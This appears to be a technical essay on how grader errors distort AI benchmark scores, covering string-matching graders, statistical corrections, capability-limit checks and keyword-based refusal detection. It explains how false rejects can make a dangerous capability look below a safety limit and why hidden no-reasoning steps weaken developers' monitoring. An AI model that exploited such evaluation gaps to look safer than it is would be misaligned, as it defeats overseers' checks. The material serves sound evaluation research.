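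The 1% to 6.5% doesn't carry over from company ownership to question answering, but the pattern should. A similarity measure wrongly accepts only answers that resemble the correct one, so almost any rule will produce few false accepts on a benchmark whose wrong answers are rarely spelled like the right ones. The same rule will do much worse when the tempting mistake has a similar spelling. For example, someone asked which king founded the Tudor dynasty is likely to confuse Henry VII with Henry VIII, and the two names have an edit-distance similarity of 0.90. The same problem arises with dates, doses, the chemical names discussed earlier, and questions that offer a choice between planet A and planet B.

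This also limits a quick test of a threshold, which is to grade responses against the reference answers to other questions and count how many pass. These are random wrong pairs, on which every method in the table scores zero. The test would catch an absurdly loose threshold, but it can't show how the grader treats the mistakes that systems are likely to make. That requires plausible wrong answers, either taken from real responses or written for the test.

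How often a string grader passes wrong answers depends as much on how many of them resemble the reference answer as on the grader itself. Suppose a grader passes 5% of the wrong answers that resemble the reference and none of the others. It would pass 0.5% of all wrong answers on a benchmark where one in ten resembles the reference, and 5% on a benchmark where they all do. An overall rate near zero might therefore mean only that the questions were easy to grade.

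### Why loosening a rule trades one error for the other

Lowering a similarity threshold can only add acceptances. Each newly accepted response corrects a false reject if it is right and creates a false accept if it is wrong.

Whether lowering the threshold is worthwhile depends on where it starts. In the citation audit, lowering it from 95% to 90% let in six more citations, three of them real. Lowering it from 90% to 80% let in another eighteen, of which only two were real. The first change might be worth making, depending on which error matters more, but the second is hard to justify for almost any purpose. A tester who looked only at the number of real citations accepted would have seen an improvement and missed the sixteen invalid ones.

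The same trade-off between methods appears with company names. Among pairs that share a word, ranking the five methods by correct pairs accepted gives the same order as ranking them by wrong pairs accepted. Sentence embeddings accepted the most of both. Two names made of similar words get similar embeddings even when the companies are unconnected, although embeddings are meant to represent meaning.

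This trade-off doesn't apply to every change to a grader. Treating "4.0" and "4" as the same number corrects false rejects without accepting any wrong number. Adding a missing correct answer to the reference list can do the same under exact match. These changes make the grader ignore only differences that don't matter, whereas a lower threshold makes it ignore every difference of a given size. A numerical margin can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts any answer off by one once the reference is 10,000 or larger. It presumably allows an error of 0.01%, which is reasonable for rounding but not for counting.

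A looser rule can also help some systems more than others. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports scores on 35,821 trivia questions under a rule that accepts a response if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. Removing the second option lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, by 1.48 points, but by only 0.31 points after the model was trained with the paper's proposed method. That method's lead over a rival training method grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points. The paper does not report how many of the affected answers were right, so the looser rule may have been crediting the other models for right answers that the stricter rule rejected, or for fragments.

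### Why an error rate doesn't transfer

A grader's error rate on one set of problems may not hold on another, even within the same subject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) ran one rule-based checker on a single model's answers to four sets of mathematics problems. The checker's precision rounded to 1 on all four, but it rejected 8% of right answers on one set and 22% on another, with the other two in between.

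Changing the system has a similar effect, as with FiD and ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, and so does changing the program's settings. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of them. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular program with particular settings, used on one kind of system and one set of questions.

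Precision also depends on the share of answers that are right, even if the grader's error rates stay the same. At the 90% threshold, CiteVal accepted 91% of real citations and 10% of invalid ones. Suppose those rates hold for two new models that each produce 200 citations. If 100 of the first model's citations are real, about 91 real and 10 invalid ones pass, so about nine in ten accepted citations are real. If only 20 of the second model's citations are real, about 18 real and 18 invalid ones pass, so only about half of the accepted citations are real.

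## What grading errors do to a benchmark score

Two numbers describe a grader's errors on a set of responses: the share of right answers it accepts, $a$, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, $b$. The effect of these errors on the score also depends on how often the system is right.

### From true accuracy to measured score

Suppose a system answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly. The grader accepts a share $a$ of those answers, plus a share $b$ of the remaining $1-p$, so the measured score is

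$$q = pa + (1-p)b$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this formula for model judges, but it applies to any grader that marks answers right or wrong. With $a$ = 0.95 and $b$ = 0.05, it gives these results per 100 questions:

| Truly right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0% |
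| 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.6% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50.0% |
| 60 | 57.0 | 2.0 | 59.0% |
| 90 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 86.0% |
| 100 | 95.0 | 0 | 95.0% |

The same grader more than doubles a true score of 4%, and more than half of the answers it accepts are then wrong. It lowers a true score of 90% by four points. At a true score of 50%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the reported score is exactly right, even though the grader mismarks one answer in twenty. A correct score is therefore weak evidence that the grader marked individual answers accurately.

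Setting $q$ equal to $p$ gives the break-even point, where the errors cancel:

$$p^* = \frac{b}{(1-a)+b}$$

The grader overstates scores below this break-even point and understates scores above it. In the table, the break-even point is 50%. For Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions, the counts in the last section imply an $a$ of about 0.80 and a $b$ of about 0.08, which puts the break-even point at 28%. Bing Chat was actually right about 80% of the time, so its measured score was much too low.

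The formula can also be written as $q = b + (a-b)p$, which is a straight line. If two systems have the same $a$ and $b$, the difference between their measured scores is

$$q_1-q_2=(a-b)(p_1-p_2)$$

At the rates in the table, a true ten-point lead appears as nine points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses $a-b$, known as Youden's J, to summarize a grader's quality. Random error from having a limited number of questions doesn't shrink with the measured lead, so detecting the same true lead takes roughly $1/(a-b)^2$ times as many questions as with an error-free grader. That is 1.2 times as many for the grader in the table and nearly twice as many at the rates for Bing Chat.

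When scores are low, grading errors distort the ratio between two scores more than the difference. If two systems' true scores are 2% and 4%, their measured scores are 6.8% and 8.6%, so a doubling looks like an increase of about a quarter.

### How a ranking reverses

A grader with the same $a$ and $b$ for every system keeps them in the right order, as long as $a$ is larger than $b$. But the rates often differ between systems. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers from two systems. The first is truly right 30% of the time, and the grader accepts 2% of its wrong answers. The second is right 27% of the time, and the grader accepts 10% of its wrong answers. Their measured scores are

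$$0.30\times0.95+0.70\times0.02=29.9\%$$

$$0.27\times0.95+0.73\times0.10=33.0\%$$

The weaker system now leads by three points.

It doesn't take a large difference in $b$ to do this. If the first system's true lead is $\delta$, the second overtakes it once its $b$ is higher by more than

$$\frac{(a-b_1)\,\delta}{1-p_2}$$

In this example that is 0.93 × 0.03 / 0.73, or just under four percentage points. If the true scores were 90% and 87%, it would take more than 21 points, because the grader would have few wrong answers to accept. For high-scoring systems, differences in $a$ matter more, and a gap of little more than three points would reverse the order of the 90% and 87% systems. A difference in $a$ is why FiD overtook ChatGPT-3.5 on Natural Questions.

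$b$ can depend on the number of attempts, as well as on the length of a system's responses and how closely its mistakes resemble the right answers. Suppose a tester counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, and each wrong attempt has an independent 2% chance of passing. A task the system never solves then passes 2% of the time with one attempt and 18% of the time with ten.

### False credit in a security benchmark

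*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how grading errors affect a ranking. Its grader looked for crashes rather than matching strings, but errors affect the scores in the same way. AI agents had to reproduce 344 known security flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. For each flaw, an agent gets the source code and the type of flaw, and has to write an input that triggers that particular flaw.

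The simplest grader runs the input and gives credit for any crash. A stricter one, which other security benchmarks use, also runs the input on a repaired version of the program and gives credit only if the repaired version doesn't crash. To find out which successes were real, the researchers inspected every input that a model judge had accepted and every crash-causing input that it had rejected. The table shows how many tasks each of three agents solved. The last column is $b$ for the crash-only grader, calculated from the published counts.

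| Program | Model | Truly solved | Crash-only grader | Stricter grader | Failures credited by crash-only grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (103 tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 49 | 58 | 18 | 17% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 36 | 42 | 16 | 9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 42 | 17 | 24% |
| SpiderMonkey (104 tasks) | GPT-5.5 | 46 | 68 | 40 | 38% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 26 | 34 | 20 | 10% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 34 | 22 | 7% |

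Under the crash-only grader, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 tied at 42 on V8, although GPT-5.4 had actually solved 13 more tasks. They tied again on SpiderMonkey, at 34, where Opus 4.6 had actually solved three more.

Lee, Liu and colleagues suggest that crash-only grading can inflate the scores of weaker systems more than those of stronger ones, because weaker systems produce more irrelevant crashes. The V8 results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 fit this, but on SpiderMonkey the strongest system gained the most, with 22 undeserved successes. More than a third of GPT-5.5's rejected inputs on SpiderMonkey caused a crash of the wrong kind or in the wrong place, compared with under 4% of Opus 4.6's. Readers could not have worked out which scores to mark down from the grader's leniency alone.

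The stricter grader reversed the ranking of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on V8, scoring them 17 and 16 when the true counts were 23 and 36. It also put the three systems within two tasks of each other. Across all the agents and programs, it rejected 204 of 464 real successes, often because the repaired program had stopped for a harmless reason or still contained a related flaw. The added condition removed most of the false accepts, but it introduced false rejects that were concentrated in the best systems.

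### When most answers are wrong

False accepts distort a score most when the system is nearly always wrong, as it is when a new capability first appears. Reasoning without written steps is one such capability, and it matters for safety. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. If a model can work through several steps without writing them down, developers can't read that part of its reasoning.

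Testers can measure this with chained questions that the model must answer immediately. An invented example is "What is the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union is the atomic number of neon?" The model has to get from neon to ten, from ten to Virginia, and from Virginia to the dogwood.

In results from January 2026, GPT-4 got 3.9% of three-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 34%. The rule was strict. A response had to consist of the answer alone, apart from a few stock openings that the program removed, so $b$ was probably close to zero. Suppose a more lenient grader had accepted every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones:

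| | Strict rule | With $b$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.0% | 37.3% |
| Difference | 30.1 points | 28.6 points |
| Ratio | 8.7 | 4.3 |

The difference hardly changes, but the ratio halves. Someone tracking how many times better the newer model had become would see half the improvement.

A $b$ of 0.05 would be easy to reach on questions like these. Some ask for a person's birth year, and an edit-distance threshold of 0.75 accepts any year with three of its four digits right. If the answer is 1923 and wrong guesses are spread evenly over 1900 to 1950, 13 of the 50 possible wrong years pass.

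Grading errors obscure small effects even more easily. When the tester added filler (a list of numbers up to 300) after each question, Claude Opus 4's score on three-step questions rose from 5% to 7%, a relative gain of 40%. With a $b$ of 0.05, the scores would have been 9.8% and 11.7%, a relative gain of about 20%.

Even a perfect grader will mark a lucky guess correct. The question set was designed so that always giving the most likely answer would score less than 5%, and GPT-4's 3.9% is within that range. Its score may therefore reflect no three-step reasoning, which makes the ratio of 8.7 a poor measure of progress even without grading errors.

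Two results from the same experiment help check the grading. With written reasoning allowed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% and its failures looked like real mistakes, so the strict rule probably rejected very few right answers. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. A system that never succeeds has a measured score of exactly $b$, so a near-zero score on questions that are too hard for it sets an upper limit on $b$.

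By September 2026 the best models were being tested on longer chains. A tester gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts, at least 20 times each, and usually required a one-word answer with no reasoning. On one chain that ended in the name of a chemical element, Astra was right in 70% of 50 attempts and Sol in none. The tester roughly estimated that Astra could manage four or five steps, including some obscure facts, and Sol two or three. A $b$ of 0.05 would raise the scores on the element chain to 71.5% and 5%, so Astra would still be far ahead. But the tester used a few hand-picked prompts and gave no error bars, so the 70% isn't comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on a much larger set.

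### Working back to the true score

If a tester knows $a$ and $b$, the score formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

Medical researchers call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it. For the measured score of 8.6%, the estimator gives (0.086 − 0.05) / 0.90, which is the true 4%.

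In practice, testers have to estimate $a$ and $b$ from a sample of responses that people have marked by hand. If the test has $n$ questions and the sample contains $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

$$\text{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+p^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0}}{(a-b)^2}$$

A longer test reduces only the first term. The other two come from the hand-marked sample, and at low scores the last one dominates, so precision depends mostly on how well the tester knows $b$. Suppose the true score is 4%, the test has 5,000 questions and people have marked 700 responses drawn at random. The 95% interval is about ±2.0 points. Treating $a$ and $b$ as exactly known would give ±0.9, which is much too narrow. That mistake is easy to make because most of the interval methods considered in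 *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* assume known error rates.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different route that doesn't require separate estimates of $a$ and $b$. It starts with the grader's average mark on all the responses and subtracts the grader's average error on the hand-marked sample:

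$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_j-y_j)$$

Here $g$ is the grader's mark (1 or 0), $y$ is the true mark, $N$ is the number of machine-graded responses and $m$ is the number marked by hand. If the grader is usually right, its errors vary little and a small sample is enough to estimate their average. If it is often wrong, the interval can be wider than the one from the hand-marked sample alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the grader's marks according to its accuracy.

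The table shows about how many responses people would have to mark to get a 95% interval of the stated width. It assumes 5,000 machine-graded responses, $a$ = 0.95 and $b$ = 0.05.

| Method | True score 60%, to within 3 points | True score 4%, to within 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-marking alone | 1,020 | 370 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 340 | 690 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 270 | 540 |
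| PPI++ | 240 | 230 |

When 60% of the responses are correct, using the grader reduces hand-marking by about three-quarters. When only 4% are correct, the first two corrections need more hand-marking than ignoring the grader, because it mismarks 5% of the responses and so makes more errors than there are correct responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the range of true scores for which the Rogan-Gladen correction beats hand-marking alone when the machine-graded test is very large. For these error rates, the range is about 6% to 94%. A tester who suspects that a capability is only just appearing would usually do better to mark a few hundred random responses by hand, or to use PPI++.

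### When correction fails

The Rogan-Gladen formula has no solution if $a$ equals $b$, because the grader is then as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, and its marks contain no information about accuracy. When $a$ and $b$ are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error in the estimates. The formula can also return impossible values, such as a corrected score of −1.1% when a system scores 4% and the tester estimates $b$ at 0.05. Testers usually report this as zero, but it may mean that their estimate of $b$ is too high for this system.

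Prediction-powered inference can fail if the share of right answers differs between the hand-marked sample and the test. Suppose 60% of the answers in the sample are right but only 4% in the test, with the same $a$ and $b$ in both. On the sample, the grader's average mark is one percentage point too low, so the method adds a point to the test's 8.6% and reports 9.6%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still returns 4%, because it requires only that $a$ and $b$ stay the same. This is an advantage when a tester wants to reuse an old hand-marked sample.

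Reuse becomes dangerous when a tester compares two systems. Applying the same $a$ and $b$ to both gives

$$\hat p_1-\hat p_2=\frac{q_1-q_2}{a-b}$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw difference, so the correction can widen the gap in a wrong ranking but never reverse the order. In the earlier example, the systems with true scores of 30% and 27% had measured scores of 29.9% and 33.0%. Correcting both with an $a$ of 0.95 and a $b$ of 0.05 gives 27.7% and 31.1%, so the weaker system's lead grows. Recovering the right order requires separate error rates for each system.

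Fiedler found this failure in real data. Two model judges graded answers by two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). That judge's $a-b$ was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

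Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false certainty but gave an interval too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate samples got the direction right but overstated Gemma 3's lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends estimating $a$ and $b$ for each system, reporting the uncertainty in both, and weakening the claim if $a-b$ is low or differs between systems. A comparison can pass this check and still be wrong. In mathematics, the two models were practically equal and the estimates of $a-b$ were compatible with no difference between them, but the shared correction still reported a clear winner.

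All of these methods also depend on the hand marks being correct. People often disagree about which answers to ambiguous questions are right, and any errors in their marks carry over into the corrected score.

### Scores held against a capability limit

A developer may decide in advance that a system needs extra safeguards if it scores above some limit $L$ on a test of a dangerous skill. If the limit refers to the true score, the tester has to convert it to $b+(a-b)L$ before comparing it with a measured score. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same conversion for limits on how often a model may fail.

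At the usual rates, the grader accepts 95% of real successes and 5% of failures, so a limit of 20% on the true score becomes a limit of 23% on the measured score. A system with a true score of 18% measures 21.2%, and a tester who forgot to convert the limit would wrongly count it as over. A strict grader can cause the opposite mistake. If it accepts 60% of real successes and no failures, the 20% limit becomes 12%, and a system with a true score of 30% measures 18%, which appears safe against the unconverted limit.

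GPT-5.5 actually solved 48% of the V8 tasks in *SEC-bench Pro*, but the stricter grader scored it at 17%. If a developer had set a limit of 30%, that grader would have put the system well below it.

False rejects are usually the more harmful error in such a test, because they can lead a developer to release a dangerous system without safeguards. They are also less likely to be discovered. When a system scores above the limit, its developer has a strong reason to read the successful attempts before delaying a release, and will probably notice if many were wrongly accepted. When a system scores below the limit, nobody has the same reason to read the failures.

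False accepts can still delay a useful system or restrict access for people who need it, such as security staff who look for flaws in their own software. Repeated false alarms might also lead a developer to raise the limit. If false accepts inflated the scores of earlier systems, a real increase in ability will look smaller than it is, as in the comparison of GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Feng and colleagues handle the two errors unequally. Their procedure presumes that a model is unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, and caps the chance of certifying an unsafe model, for instance at 5%. It accepts whatever chance of withholding a safe model results from that. For a limit on a dangerous skill, the tester would clear a system only if its measured score fell below

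$$b+(a-b)L-1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n}+L^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_1}+(1-L)^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_0}}$$

where $L'$ is the converted limit. With a limit of 20%, 1,000 test questions, and 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by hand, the cut-off is 19.3%. A system whose true score is 16% would pass only about half the time. More hand-marking, especially of wrong answers, would bring the cut-off closer to 23%.

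When successes are rare, a tester can also use a lenient grader as a filter and have people read the attempts it accepts. Suppose a system really solves 40 of 1,000 dangerous tasks. A grader with the usual error rates accepts about 86 attempts, including 48 that failed. People reading those 86 would find the failures, and only the two or so real successes that the grader rejected would go undetected. A grader that rejects real successes as often as the stricter one in *SEC-bench Pro* would miss about 18 of the 40, and finding them would mean reading more than 900 rejected attempts.

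## Refusals and harmful answers judged by keywords

Testers who ask a system for something harmful usually want to know whether it refused. A system can refuse in many ways, so instead of a single reference answer, some testers store a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". A program searches each response for these phrases and counts the response as a refusal if it finds one, or as compliance if it finds none. This is substring search with a list in place of a reference answer, and it ignores both the request and the rest of the response.

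### Two inferences inside the rule

A tester who uses this rule infers that a response containing a listed phrase is a refusal. Many testers also infer that a response without one gives the harmful help requested. Both inferences can be wrong, as five invented responses show. Each responds to a request for an email that would trick office staff into revealing their passwords.

| Response | Listed phrase? | Keyword verdict | Does it help? |
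|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | yes | refusal | no |
| That would hurt people. Let's look at how to protect your staff. | no | compliance | no |
| I'm sorry your last draft failed. Here is a better one: […] | yes | refusal | yes |
| Email came into use in the 1970s. | no | compliance | no |
| (empty) | no | compliance | no |

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, defines refusal by content rather than keywords. A response counts as fulfilment if it has substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. Everything else counts as a refusal, including a response that opens with "Sure" and then offers nothing useful. By this definition, the keyword verdict is right only in the first row.

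Listed phrases also turn up in ordinary answers. "I cannot recommend this museum highly enough" contains "I cannot". *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) includes "I don't" and "It is illegal" in its list, so a correct answer about cycling on a motorway could count as a refusal. Punctuation can also cause a grader to miss a refusal. If the list has "I can't" with a straight apostrophe and the system writes a curly one, the strings don't match unless the program converts them first.

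Models sometimes return empty responses. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the language of a request affects how often models refuse it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, returned 18 empty responses out of about 2,700, two of which the provider had blocked. Zhou and colleagues treated all 18 as missing. Xie and colleagues' definition would count them as refusals, while a keyword rule would count them as compliance. The choice hardly matters for 18 responses, but if a service blocked every harmful answer before it reached the tester, a keyword rule would rate the service as completely compliant.

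The request determines which error does more damage. XSTest, a benchmark that several of these studies use, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to annihilate bed bugs. When the grader misses a refusal, the system looks more dangerous than it is if the question was unsafe, and more helpful than it is if the question was safe.

### Forty-one missed refusals

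Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 language models to design toxic proteins and needed an automatic way to identify refusals. To compare graders, they had two people label the same 200 responses, spread across all 32 models, as refusal or compliance. The two agreed on 90.5% (kappa 0.81) and settled the rest by discussion. The keyword grader searched for 31 phrases from HarmBench, another safety benchmark. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

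| | People: refusal | People: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords: refusal | 53 | 4 | 57 |
| Keywords: compliance | 41 | 102 | 143 |
| Total | 94 | 106 | 200 |

When the grader found a phrase, the response was nearly always a refusal (precision 93.0%). But it found a phrase in only 53 of the 94 refusals (recall 56.4%). Quan and colleagues say the models mostly worded the other 41 indirectly. Kappa was 0.54. The keyword rule would give a refusal rate of 28.5%, whereas people found 47%. It would also count 143 compliant responses instead of 106, over a third too many. These counts don't measure whether the compliant responses were harmful.

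Two model judges did better on the same responses. GPT-4o missed 10 refusals and wrongly marked 2 compliant responses as refusals, for a kappa of 0.88. The judge that Xie and colleagues had trained for SORRY-Bench missed 7 and wrongly marked 13, for a kappa of 0.80. By Quan and colleagues' own figures, GPT-4o's precision was 97.7%, higher than that of keyword matching, although they describe keyword matching as the most precise of the three.

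The 28.5% and 47% apply only to this sample. The 32 models refused about 20% of all requests on average, so an even random sample would have contained about 40 refusals instead of 94. The trained judge doesn't explain the gap, because it produced the 20% figure and also marked half of the sample as refusals. The sample must have over-represented refusals in some way. If the true refusal rate were 20% and the keyword error rates stayed the same, the rule would label about 14% of responses as refusals, and its precision would drop to just under 80%. Recall wouldn't change, but the estimate is based on only 94 refusals, so the true value could plausibly be between 46% and 66%.

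A rate of missed refusals this high can make a very cautious model look careless. According to the trained judge, Claude Opus 4.6 refused all 631 requests in the full study. If the keyword grader missed its refusals at the average rate, the model would appear to comply with 44% of the requests. The misses are unlikely to be spread evenly across models, because the grader depends on phrasing. A model that always answers "I can't help with that" would get a refusal rate of 100%, while one that always changes the subject would get close to 0%, even if both were equally cautious.

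Keywords are therefore much better for finding examples of refusals than for counting them. An evaluator who searches transcripts for refusal phrases, as the government network's guidance suggests, can expect most hits to be actual refusals, but can't conclude from a lack of hits that the system attempted every task.

### Where keywords did well

The keyword rule looks much better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). Three of the paper's authors each labelled 450 responses to XSTest, and all three agreed on 401. On those 401, a phrase list matched their verdict 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80), making about 40 errors. WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals and harmful content, matched it 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93), making about 15 errors.

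Leaving out the disputed responses makes both graders look better. The phrase list agreed with any single annotator on only 84% to 88% of responses. In one disputed case, a model told the user that as an AI it couldn't give specific pest control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs. In another, the user asked where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard classified both responses as refusals. The published percentages imply that it matched the majority label on only about 17 of the 49 disputed responses, so a trained classifier can also be unreliable on partial help.

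Cao and colleagues relied on keywords to test a method that makes models refuse fewer harmless questions. They hired three people to check the refusal rates of two models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, on XSTest and on OKTest, which has 300 safe questions containing harmful-sounding words. The keyword rates came close to the human ones, and Cao and colleagues concluded that string matching was good enough for their paper. They report only a chart of refusal rates, though, and the rates can be close even when keywords misjudge individual answers, because opposite errors cancel out.

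Cao and colleagues' main result probably doesn't depend on the grader. By keywords, Llama 2's refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions fell from 58% to 9.2%, too large a drop for a few stray phrases to explain. They noticed that models treated with their method tended to refuse in more fixed phrases, which a keyword list covers well. If so, the grader caught a larger share of refusals after the treatment than before, and the true drop may have been slightly larger than reported.

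### Why the results differ

The most likely reason for the difference is that some models word their refusals more uniformly than others. A short list of keywords is enough to catch the refusals of a model that nearly always apologises in the same way. In the extreme case of Llama 2, the keyword rule marked all its responses to XSTest's 200 unsafe questions as refusals, so it can't have missed any there.

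Quan and colleagues studied 32 models from many developers. In their full study, about three-quarters of all refusals came from five models, three versions of Claude and two of GPT-5. Most of these are newer than the HarmBench list, which dates from 2024 and includes phrases typical of early chat models. If newer models explain their reasons or offer an alternative instead of apologising, a list compiled from older models' responses will miss these refusals. An unchanged grader can therefore become less accurate as new generations of models refuse in different ways.

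Even a single model can refuse in several ways. Joad and colleagues describe refusals on ethical grounds, refusals in which the model says that as an AI it lacks some ability, and replies that ask for missing context. A typical keyword list catches the first two kinds fairly well but is unlikely to catch the third, in which a model might say "Please tell me more context!"

None of the studies measured how varied the refusals were, so this explanation remains an inference. The studies also used different lists and samples. Joad and colleagues dropped responses that people disagreed on, while Quan and colleagues kept theirs. This difference can't explain the whole gap. The two annotators in the biosecurity study disagreed on 19 responses. Even if the keyword grader had been wrong about all 19, dropping them would leave 26 errors in 181 responses, or 86% agreement, still below the 90% on XSTest.

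### SORRY-Bench's comparison of graders

Xie and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in 2024. Six of them labelled 7,040 responses as fulfilment or refusal, and they used 4,400 of the labels to test automatic graders. The times in the table are for one pass over the benchmark's 440 responses.

| Grader | Kappa with people | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.37 | 0 seconds |
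| Llama Guard 2 (safety classifier) | 0.39 | 13 seconds |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.61 | 13 seconds |
| BERT, trained on the human labels | 0.75 | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, trained on the human labels | 0.81 | 11 seconds |

The keyword score is lower here than in either later study, partly because of how Xie and colleagues chose the responses. Half of the responses were to reworded or translated versions of the requests. Some models repeated a translated request, and others produced nonsense. Both kinds of response count as refusals under the content definition because they give no help, but they are unlikely to contain an apology, so a keyword rule does badly on them even if it catches every explicit refusal.

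This comparison weakens the usual argument that string matching's errors are acceptable because it takes little compute. BERT is a small language model from 2018, and after training on 2,640 labelled responses it reached twice the kappa of the keyword list in about four seconds. The human labelling took the most work, but a later tester doesn't have to repeat it. The classifiers also had an advantage in this test because they had been trained on other responses to the same 440 requests, labelled by the same people. That advantage seems to have been small for the Mistral judge, which scored almost the same, 0.80, on Quan and colleagues' responses to different requests, labelled by different annotators.

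WildGuard's kappa changed far more, from 0.61 in SORRY-Bench to 0.93 on the undisputed XSTest responses. Testers therefore have to recheck a classifier on their own responses, as they would a string grader. Agreement also depends on how refusal is defined. If a classifier is trained to detect that a model is declining, its labels will differ from those of people who count every useless answer as a refusal.

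Model judges, unlike string graders, can refuse to give a verdict, which can remove the most dangerous subjects from a test. Xie and colleagues found that one version of Llama 3 often reacted to the unsafe request it was supposed to be grading and declined to give a verdict. They counted these cases as disagreements with people, which gave the model a kappa of −0.51. When Zhou and colleagues asked a model to check whether translated requests had kept their meaning, it returned no verdict on 117 of 2,205 items, 105 of which concerned chemical or biological harm. Only 3 of the 17 requests on those subjects remained in the final analysis.

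### Refusing and causing harm

Even a perfect refusal grader wouldn't measure how much harmful help a system gives, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be wrong, vague or useless. Someone has to examine the content to find out.

Quan and colleagues did this with software that checked whether each response contained a protein sequence of reasonable length, whether the sequence resembled natural toxins closely enough to be plausible, and whether another program predicted that it was toxic. They counted a response as a functional risk only if it passed every check. The table shows five of the 32 models.

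| Model | Requests refused | Responses that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A tester who counted every response that wasn't a refusal as harmful would give the last three models the same score, 100%. About a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's responses were a risk by the software's checks, and none of Ministral's were. GPT-5.2 refused over two-fifths of the requests but still produced about as many risky responses as DeepSeek-V3, because the answers it did give passed the checks more often. Across all 32 models, refusal rate and functional risk had almost no correlation (−0.05).

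Despite that correlation, the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had risk rates of 1.1% or lower. Among the other 27, models that refused more often tended to have higher risk rates (a correlation of 0.47). Quan and colleagues attribute this to ability, since the models that refused some requests were also better at writing protein sequences. A low risk rate can therefore mean that a model is careful or that it is incapable, and the refusal rate helps show which.

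The software is an imperfect grader too. Nobody made the proteins or tested them in a laboratory, so a sequence that passes every check is only predicted to work. Quan and colleagues based the plausibility limits on natural toxins, yet the limits would exclude about 17% of those toxins. Still, the software examines the part of the response that could do damage, unlike a list of phrases.

Model judges recognise refusals more reliably than harmful answers. In the biosecurity study, GPT-4o came close to the human verdict on refusals, but the best model judge detected only 17.5% of the responses that passed every software check. A refusal is usually clear from the wording, whereas a string of letters that encodes a toxin looks much like one that encodes nothing. Some of the missed responses may have been harmless, since the software can be wrong, but that is unlikely to explain most of a gap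 this large.

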